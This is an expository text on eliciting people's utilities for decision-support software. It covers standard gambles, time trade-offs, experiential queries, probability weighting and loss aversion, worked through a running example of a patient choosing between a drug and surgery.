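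Researchers often show the chances as a picture. Krabbe and colleagues had students divide a circle into two parts, one for the chance of recovery and one for the chance of the worst outcome, and Dolan and colleagues used boards. The comparison of boards with booklets shows that such aids change the answers. It is weaker evidence that they make the answers more accurate, since nobody knows the respondents' actual utilities.

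Long descriptions are another source of difficulty. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, argue that people can't manage gambles over complete outcomes with more than a handful of attributes, and propose "local" gambles over a few attributes at a time. Their method applies when utility is a sum of parts, as in the prenatal testing model. One of their examples has seven attributes:

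u = u₁(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₆) + u₂(x₁, x₂, x₇) + u₃(x₂, x₄) + u₄(x₄, x₅) + u₅(x₅, x₆).

For example, a query about x₄ and x₅ fixes x₂ and x₆ at standard values because they share a part with x₄ and x₅. The query can omit x₁, x₃ and x₇. Whatever their values, they contribute the same amount to the sure option and to both results of the gamble, so that amount cancels.

The person's answer places the combination of x₄ and x₅ between a local best and a local worst combination. To convert this answer to the full utility scale, the system also needs the utilities of two complete outcomes, one for each local endpoint. If they are 0.9 and 0.7 and the person is indifferent at p = 0.5, the utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. A mistake of 0.1 in the local answer would change this by only 0.02. But half of any error in either endpoint's utility carries over to the result, and finding those utilities still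 requires gambles over complete outcomes. Braziunas and Boutilier show that a program can choose local queries fast enough for an interactive session with 26 attributes. They assume, plausibly, that local queries are also easier for the person to answer, but the computing-time result doesn't show this.

The system can also wait to ask until the person has experienced the outcome. Hui and Boutilier tested this with their formatting software. In the usual, hypothetical version of the query, 13 people imagined using a suggestion toolbar whose quality was always the same, or one that was sometimes the best and sometimes the worst. In the experiential version, 8 people completed ten formatting tasks under each option before choosing. If p was 0.7, the best toolbar appeared in seven of the ten tasks and the worst in three.

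The people who only imagined the toolbars needed more explanation and sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. Those who tried the toolbars understood the queries readily but got tired, because a full interview took two hours instead of 30 minutes. Two compromises worked fairly well. One was a training session followed by hypothetical queries, which took 30 minutes in total. The other added five experiential queries at the start and took an hour. Participants found the queries easier to understand with both, and the longer version gave utilities closer to those from full experience.

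Experience tended to raise the value people gave the suggestions. Hui and Boutilier believe the higher values are nearer the truth but say their experiment can't establish this. The evidence for the difference is also weak. The difference was statistically significant for all the utilities taken together but for only one of them individually. With 16 or more separate tests, chance alone would produce about one such result.

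Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, choose queries using a model in which a question is less burdensome and its answer less noisy if the person has recently been in the situation concerned. A thermostat might ask how much money a household would need to save to accept one degree more for an hour, and ask it while the house is at about that temperature. The system may even change the temperature to ask a better question. The method did better than simpler strategies in tests on a mixture of real and synthetic data, but the link between experience and accuracy was an assumption of the model.

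A doctor can't let a patient try out condition x before choosing a treatment. A patient who already has x can answer from experience, but such patients tend to give x a higher utility than people without it do. The system would therefore need a prior based on other patients with x.

### What each question is worth

The running decision shows how error rates and burden combine. An error-free answer at p = 0.65 is worth 0.0305, the average benefit from giving the drug to the patients it suits. If patients answer wrongly at a fixed rate e, a share e of this benefit is lost. The same share of the patients who should have surgery will get the drug instead, and if all of them did, the average loss would be 0.0705. The value of the query is therefore

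(1 − e) × 0.0305 − e × 0.0705 = 0.0305 − 0.101e.

At e = 0.1, the query's value is 0.0204. If the burden of answering is 0.025, the system should ask a careful respondent, whose error rate is below about 5%, but not one who errs 10% of the time. Above 30%, the query has no value even if answering is no burden, because the system should recommend surgery whatever the patient says.

However, a burden of 0.025 is very large on this scale. Since death has utility 0 and full recovery has utility 1, it is as bad as a 2.5% chance of dying instead of recovering fully, and hardly anyone would accept that risk to avoid one question. For decisions about life and death, the direct burden of a query will rarely be a good reason not to ask it. Fatigue matters more, since tired people make more mistakes. But in software that suggests fonts, where the best outcome is only slightly better than the worst,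 a few seconds of annoyance could easily outweigh the benefit of an answer.

Easier questions should be compared with the gamble on the information they provide as well as the effort they require. A rating gives some information about strength of preference, but it involves no risk or sacrifice and measures something different. In the Dutch study, a state with some problems in self-care, usual activities and mood had a mean of 0.82 by gamble and 0.47 on the rating scale. If x were such a state, the gamble value would favour the drug and the rating would favour surgery. Both scales had the worst imaginable health at the bottom instead of death, so neither number applies directly to this patient, but the gap shows that treating a rating as a utility in software could lead to a different treatment choice.

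Krabbe and colleagues found a simple curve that converts between average ratings and average gamble results, and it accounts for 96% of the variation between states. It works much less well for individuals. For a given state, the correlation between a person's rating and gamble was only about 0.22, compared with 0.69 between the time trade-off and the gamble. The students completed the gamble and the time trade-off in the same session and the ratings ten days earlier, which may have widened the difference between the correlations.

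The table compares the value of different questions about x, before subtracting any burden. For the rating and the time trade-off, it assumes that answers are jointly normal with u(x), have the correlations just given, and have been converted to the gamble's scale. The pairwise choices involve the two other conditions from earlier sections, a milder one with mean utility 0.75 and a worse one with mean utility 0.5.

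| Question | Value |
|---|---|
| Gamble at p = 0.65, no errors | 0.0305 |
| Gamble at p = 0.65, 10% errors | 0.0204 |
| Time trade-off | 0.0168 |
| Choice between x and the milder condition, no errors | 0.0122 |
| Gamble at p = 0.65, 20% errors | 0.0103 |
| Rating | 0.0007 |
| Choice between x and the worse condition, no errors | 0 |

The rating's value is slightly understated because noise in the gambles lowers the correlation, but correcting for that noise would raise the value only to about 0.002. The choice between x and the milder condition is surprisingly useful for a question without numbers. About 11% of patients would prefer x, and for them the estimate of u(x) rises from 0.6 to 0.79, enough to recommend the drug. That inference depends entirely on the prior for both conditions. If the milder condition were x with less pain, everyone would prefer the milder condition and the answer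 would have no value.

Based on these figures, the gamble is the best single question as long as fewer than about 14% of answers are wrong. Above that rate, the time trade-off is better, although it takes several choices instead of one. An error-free pairwise choice would be better than the gamble if the gamble's error rate were above about 18%. The time trade-off also leaves out the patient's attitude to risk, which matters here because surgery is a gamble between recovery and death.

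Pairwise choices suit decisions whose outcomes are certain, because the system then needs only the order of preference. They also work well for confirming which outcomes belong at the ends of the scale. Ratings are useful early in an interview, to get the person thinking about each state, and in surveys that need only group averages. A time trade-off makes sense for long-lasting conditions when patients can't cope with probabilities. The standard gamble is worth its extra difficulty when the options are risky, the decision is close, and the patient's response to a practice question with an obvious answer suggests that they understand the format.

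## When people do not weigh chances as expected utility says

Random mistakes partly cancel over many answers, but a consistent distortion doesn't. Suppose a patient whose utility for condition x is 0.6 treats a 70% chance as if it were much smaller. If the patient is offered a gamble with p = 0.7 ten times, they choose x for sure every time. After these ten answers, the updated distribution puts almost all its probability on u(x) being above 0.7.

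### The certainty effect and probability weighting

*Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) illustrates this kind of distortion with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference means u($3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u($4,000). Dividing both sides by four makes 0.25 × u($3,000) greater than 0.2 × u($4,000), which contradicts the second preference, so no utility function fits both choices. The extra attraction of a sure thing is called the certainty effect, and every standard gamble query has a sure option.

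Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory explains such choices by probability weighting, the tendency to treat a stated chance p as if it were a different number w(p). Their formula, with the parameter they estimated for gains, is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

| Stated chance p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w(p) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

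Chances below about 0.34 get too much weight and larger ones too little. If the parameter is 1 instead of 0.61, w(p) equals p and the theory reduces to expected utility for gambles like these.

When a patient weights probabilities, the gamble in a query is worth w(p) × 1 + (1 − w(p)) × 0 = w(p) to them. The patient therefore compares u(x) with w(p), but the system treats the answer as a comparison with p.

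For the patient with u(x) = 0.6, w(0.7) is about 0.53, so the patient chooses x for certain over the gamble. The patient also chooses x at p = 0.75, where the weight is 0.57, but switches to the gamble at p = 0.8, where it is 0.61. The patient would be indifferent at about p = 0.79. The three answers are consistent with each other, and a system that assumes expected utility and error-free answers places u(x) between 0.75 and 0.8. It then estimates the drug's expected utility at about 0.82 and recommends the drug. The drug's true expected utility is 0.68 and surgery's is 0.72, so the patient loses 0.04 by following the recommendation.

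The same problem affects the most valuable query in the running decision, at p = 0.65. Since w(0.65) is about 0.50, everyone with u(x) above 0.50 takes x and gets the drug. If all patients weighted chances by this formula, 37% of them would get the drug when surgery had the higher expected utility, and the value of the query would fall from 0.0305 to about 0.009.

A system that included the formula could correct for the weighting. From the answer at 0.7, it would infer only that u(x) is above 0.53, which does not settle whether to recommend surgery. It could then offer p = 0.85, where the weight is about 0.65. The patient would take the gamble, and the system would correctly recommend surgery.

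### A test with simulated users

Hines and Larson tested what happens when a system doesn't know that its user weights chances by the formula above. They implemented Wang and Boutilier's regret-based method with standard gamble queries, and simulated a user who valued an amount of money at that amount to the power 0.88. The outcomes were $0, $3,500 and two amounts in between, which they varied in steps of $50. The system had to choose between a 95% chance of the higher of these two and an 85% chance of $3,500. It stopped asking questions once it could supposedly guarantee a regret of at most 0.01.

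| Regret above the guaranteed bound | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5% |
| Up to 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 8.5% |
| More than 0.15 | 4% |

The guarantee failed in 31.5% of runs. Suppose the higher middle amount is $2,600, which has a utility of 0.77 for this user. From the user's answers, the system estimates that utility as 0.94. It therefore calculates an expected utility of 0.89 for a 95% chance of $2,600 and chooses this over the other option, which has an expected utility of 0.85. The true expected utility of the chosen option is 0.73, so the user loses 0.12.

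(The paper describes the regret as calculated with the user's own weighting function. That can't be right, because no run could then exceed the bound by much more than 0.1. Scoring by expected utility would put about 19%, 8.5% and 5% of runs in the three bands, very close to the published figures. Scored by the user's own weighting, the system would err in about a fifth of runs, and by less.)

Hines and Larson chose chances close to 1 because weighting matters most there, so the failure rate would probably be lower for a typical decision. But a system can't detect the failure from its own bound, which shrinks just as it would for a user who doesn't distort chances.

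### The trade-off method

One remedy is to ask questions in which the weights cancel. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe do this by having people compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome. In their first experiment, people imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations. With one disease, the common operation gave 5 years of life and the new one gave 2. With the other disease, the common operation gave 6 years and the new one gave Y years. Participants stated the Y that made the operations equally good.

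Call that answer Y₁. If a is the weight a person gives to the second disease and b the weight for the first, indifference means

a × [u(Y₁) − u(6)] = b × [u(5) − u(2)].

The next question replaces the 6 years with Y₁ and asks for a new switching value, Y₂:

a × [u(Y₂) − u(Y₁)] = b × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are equal, so the step from 6 to Y₁ is worth as much as the step from Y₁ to Y₂. This holds for any a and b that stay the same from one question to the next. The researcher doesn't need to know the probabilities. Four questions gave average values of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has utility 0 and each person's last value has utility 1, the three values in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

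Wakker and Deneffe then asked some of the same people for indifference probabilities, using each person's own values as the sure outcomes. They did the same with sums of money. Under expected utility, the answers should equal the trade-off utilities in the first column.

| Trade-off utility | Gamble answer, years of life | Gamble answer, money | Answer predicted by w(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
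| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

All the gamble answers are too high, and much more so for years of life than for money. Probability weighting explains only part of this, since Tversky and Kahneman's formula predicts an answer below 0.25 in the first row. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people who have to answer with a probability also pay too much attention to probabilities, which makes them reluctant to take the risk. A yes-or-no query at a fixed p may reduce that effect, though their experiments didn't test this.

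The method has drawbacks. Each question involves two gambles, and measuring the same number of utilities takes one more question than with the standard gamble. Every answer feeds into the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors in individual answers are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth value is about three times the error in the first. Wakker and Deneffe had to drop nine of the 54 people in the life-duration experiment for missing or inconsistent answers, and four more because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent. About a fifth of participants across both experiments added the same amount each time, which may have been a shortcut.

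The method needs outcomes that vary smoothly, but condition x is a single state of health. A system could therefore apply the method to years in full health and then ask a time trade-off question about x. Suppose 20 healthy years have utility 1 and the method gives 9 healthy years a utility of 0.6. If a patient finds 9 healthy years as good as 20 years with x, then u(x) = 0.6, and the calculation uses no stated probability.

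### Hines and Larson's queries

The trade-off method produces utilities at fixed steps, which may not be the ones that matter to the decision. Hines and Larson designed queries that can concentrate on the useful part of the scale:

1. Two trade-off questions find an amount z that lies as far above the best outcome as the best outcome lies above the worst. Its utility is therefore 2.
2. A binary search finds a chance p* such that a chance p* of z is as good as a chance 1 − p* of the best outcome. The weight of p* is then half the weight of 1 − p*.
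3. For any two amounts s and t with known utilities, the person names an amount v. A chance p* of t (otherwise s) must be as good as a chance 1 − p* of v (otherwise s). The utility of v is then exactly midway between those of s and t.

A person who follows expected utility has p* = 1/3, while the simulated user above has a p* of about 0.24. The system repeats the third step, each time using the pair of amounts with the largest expected reduction in regret.

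In simulations with 27 possible decisions, the actual regret was typically about 0.01 by the fifth query of the third kind. These queries also reduced the guaranteed bound faster than standard gambles did for users who followed expected utility. But Hines and Larson didn't count the set-up questions, which averaged 14, and each of these queries was answered with an exact amount, which gives much more information than a yes or no. The simulated users also made no errors, and Hines and Larson concede that real people may be unable to compare such gambles accurately enough. The method suits money better than medicine, where no outcome is as much better than full recovery as full recovery is better than death.

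### Estimating the weighting as well as the utility

A system can keep the standard gamble if it also learns the patient's w, but it cannot learn w from queries about x alone. A patient with u(x) = 0.6 and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting switches at p = 0.79, and so does a patient with u(x) = 0.79 and no distortion. Both give the same answers at every p, so the system needs another kind of question to tell them apart.

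One source is choices about money. Toubia and colleagues' adaptive method estimates a weighting parameter from such choices, but it assumes a particular formula for w. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, by Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues, describes a procedure called Fast and Simple Elicitation that doesn't assume one. In their laboratory study, 71 people in Paris chose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid either €120 or €10. If utility is proportional to money over this small range, a person who is indifferent between €65 and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of €120 has w(0.6) = 0.5, because €65 is halfway between the two prizes.

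The program keeps an upper and a lower bound on w at every probability. It assumes only that w rises with p and that a flexible curve made of five pieces can describe it. Each question uses the probability where the bounds are furthest apart and the sure amount halfway between them, so either answer halves that gap. The program stops once the gap is below 0.1 everywhere. Going through the whole procedure twice would take 21 questions on average. The approach is similar to the one Chen, Liu and Xu use for utilities, and neither needs a prior distribution or a model of how errors are distributed.

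*Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* reports that the estimated curves predicted new choices by an online sample better than those from other procedures. The assumption about money also looks reasonable. When Bertani and colleagues measured utility by the trade-off method in 60 more people, the average power was 1.07, statistically indistinguishable from 1. A greater weakness is that the basic procedure treats every answer as correct. In simulations, adding three or five checking questions helped mainly when errors were frequent and equally likely at every probability. In other cases, the added questions introduced more errors.

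A curve learned from money may not apply to health. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured weighting directly in choices about length of life, with 99 students in sessions of about 55 minutes. They also measured loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. If a patient thinks of x as the starting point, recovery is a gain and death a loss. Indifference at p then means

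u(x) = w₊(p) / (w₊(p) + λ × w₋(1 − p)),

where λ is the extra weight on losses, and w₊ and w₋ are the weighting functions for gains and losses.

The median λ was 2. The median weighting parameter for gains was 0.92, much closer than 0.61 to 1, the value for no distortion. With that weighting alone, the patient with u(x) = 0.6 would be indifferent at about 0.61 and would correctly take the gamble at 0.7. With λ = 2 and no weighting, the patient would be indifferent at 0.75 and would wrongly take x at 0.7. Loss aversion may therefore be a greater problem than weighting in medical queries. It also fits Wakker and Deneffe's results for years of life better than weighting does, predicting answers of 0.40, 0.67 and 0.86.

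For the mildest state in the study, the correction lowered the average from 0.75 to 0.51 for the standard gamble and from 0.67 to 0.49 for the time trade-off. The results of the two methods differed significantly before the correction but not after it. When Lipman and colleagues used Tversky and Kahneman's formula instead of each person's measured curve, a gap of 0.10 remained.

But agreement between the methods doesn't show that the corrected values are right. A utility of about 0.5 is very low for this mild health state, whose official Dutch value is 0.876, and the correction moved the estimates further from that value. The correction also depends on what people take as their starting point. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* says it is still an open question whether and how to correct health valuations for loss aversion.

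Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, argue that the theory behind the corrections needs to explain experimental data much better than it does. Researchers also dispute whether the weight of a chance depends on how its outcome ranks among the others, as the theory assumes. Wakker (2022), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence*, defends this assumption against an experiment that he says tested it where the effect was already known to be weak. The trade-off method doesn't need the assumption, because its derivation works for any fixed weights a and b.

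### Checks that expose a distortion

A patient who consistently underweights large chances can answer a repeated query the same way and rank health states sensibly, so neither check reveals the distortion. To detect it, the system has to ask questions to which such a patient's answers would contradict a prediction of expected utility.

The simplest check removes the sure outcome. After the patient's answers have placed u(x) near 0.79, the system can offer a choice between a 50% chance of x and a 30% chance of full recovery, where the patient otherwise dies. A patient whose true u(x) is 0.79 prefers the chance of x, which is worth 0.40 against 0.30. The patient with u(x) = 0.6 and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting prefers the chance of recovery, which has a weighted value of 0.32 against 0.25. One unexpected answer could be a mistake, so the system should ask a second question of this kind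 before it changes its model.

A chained gamble gives another check. Suppose an intermediate state has a true utility of 0.4. The patient who distorts chances is indifferent at 0.46 when asked about it directly. If the intermediate state then replaces death as the bad result of the gamble for x, the patient is indifferent at 0.33. The system calculates u(x) = 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.46 = 0.64, but the direct gamble gave 0.79. Without distortion, both routes would give 0.6. *The internal consistency of the standard gamble* uses this general kind of consistency to compare five possible corrections, which combine probability weighting and loss aversion in different ways.

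For gambles over money, the researcher can replace the probability with a weight. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) asked 34 students what sure amounts they found as good as certain gambles. The chance of the better prize was one third in one series of gambles and two thirds in the other. Under expected utility, both series should give the same utility curve, but the curves differed significantly. The curves agreed once the researchers replaced two thirds with a weight of 0.51 and left one third unchanged, as earlier estimates of w suggested.

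### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Even when a person's answers are consistent, a utility derived from gambles may reflect their attitude to risk as well as how they feel about the outcome. Suppose two patients both feel that life with x is halfway between death and recovery. One doesn't mind risk and is indifferent at p = 0.5, while the other hates risk and is indifferent at p = 0.8. Expected utility then assigns life with x a utility of 0.5 for the first patient and 0.8 for the second.

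After von Neumann and Morgenstern, most economists concluded that a utility derived from choices between gambles describes only choices under risk. On this view, it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another, and asking people directly about that has no scientific standing. Abdellaoui and colleagues argue that much of the problem arises because expected utility attributes a person's whole attitude to risk to the utility function. If a probability weighting function accounts for part of that attitude, the remaining utility may match strength of preference.

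An experiment with 47 students compared two ways of measuring utility. The trade-off method gave a series of amounts, starting at 5,000 French francs, that were equally spaced in utility. The students also judged, without any gambles, which of two changes in wealth mattered more, for example from 5,000 to 6,800 francs or from 6,800 to 14,800. These judgments gave a second series. The third amount after the starting point averaged 14,244 francs in the first series and 15,076 in the second, and none of the differences between the series was statistically significant.

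This is decent evidence that the two utilities are the same for money, but not proof. All five amounts that could differ were higher in the second series, and a sample of 47 could miss a moderate difference. The payments were hypothetical. Abdellaoui and colleagues also mention a method that compared two risky options, where correcting for weighting made the disagreement worse. They blame a bias in questions that people answer with a probability, which include standard gambles that ask for an indifference probability.

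In health, the gap between methods is larger. For the state that the Dutch students valued at 0.82 by gamble but 0.47 by rating, Tversky and Kahneman's formula lowers the gamble value to about 0.62, which closes a little over half the gap. The rest could reflect loss aversion, or ratings that don't measure strength of preference well.

### Correcting the answers or respecting them

The patient with u(x) = 0.6 might also weight chances when comparing the treatments themselves. In cumulative prospect theory, the drug is worth w(0.2) + (1 − w(0.2)) × 0.6 = 0.70 and surgery w(0.72) = 0.55. The patient would choose the drug, although surgery has the higher expected utility. If all patients weight chances this way, the system's policy determines who gets the drug.

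| Policy | Recommend the drug when u(x) is above |
|---|---|
| Correct the answers, then apply expected utility | 0.65 |
| Take the answers at face value | 0.50 |
| Correct the answers, then apply the patient's own weighting | 0.39 |

Taking the answers at face value follows neither principle. It removes the weighting from the treatments but leaves it in the utilities.

The case for expected utility is that advice should improve on unaided choice. Someone who treats a 72% chance of recovery as 55% may be misjudging it, and would not want an adviser to copy the mistake. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes correcting the utilities when the biases cannot be resolved with the person in an interactive session. In the paper's experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between two ways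 of measuring utility.

In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) argues that doctors who defer to patients about how good each outcome is should also defer to them about risk. Makins gives two reasons. Respecting a patient's autonomy means approximating the choice the patient would make, which depends on their attitude to risk. And if satisfying people's preferences is good for them, or is at least a sign of what is good for them, the same applies to their preferences about risk. Some decision theorists, including Lara Buchak, hold that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possibilities.

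Makins thinks doctors should follow only the attitudes to risk that patients endorse on reflection, since some patients always play safe but wish they were bolder, and others take risks that they regard as foolhardy. He leaves open whether doctors should defer to a patient whose preferences really are irrational.

With this condition, the two sides disagree less than they first appear to, since a patient who has misread a probability is unlikely to endorse the mistake. A system could show the patient that 72 of 100 people recover after surgery and 28 die, and ask whether avoiding that risk of death matters enough to accept that they will probably live with x. A patient who still prefers the drug has given a reason to respect the choice. However, patients may find it hard to say which attitudes they endorse, and how a doctor asks could affect their answer.

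Applying an average correction without checking whether a patient needs it can lead to the wrong treatment. Suppose a patient has u(x) = 0.7 and does not distort chances. The corrected query offers p = 0.85, the patient rightly takes the gamble, and the system infers that u(x) is below 0.65. It then recommends surgery, worth 0.72, when the drug is worth 0.76. The loss of 0.04 equals what the correction gains for the patient who does distort chances.
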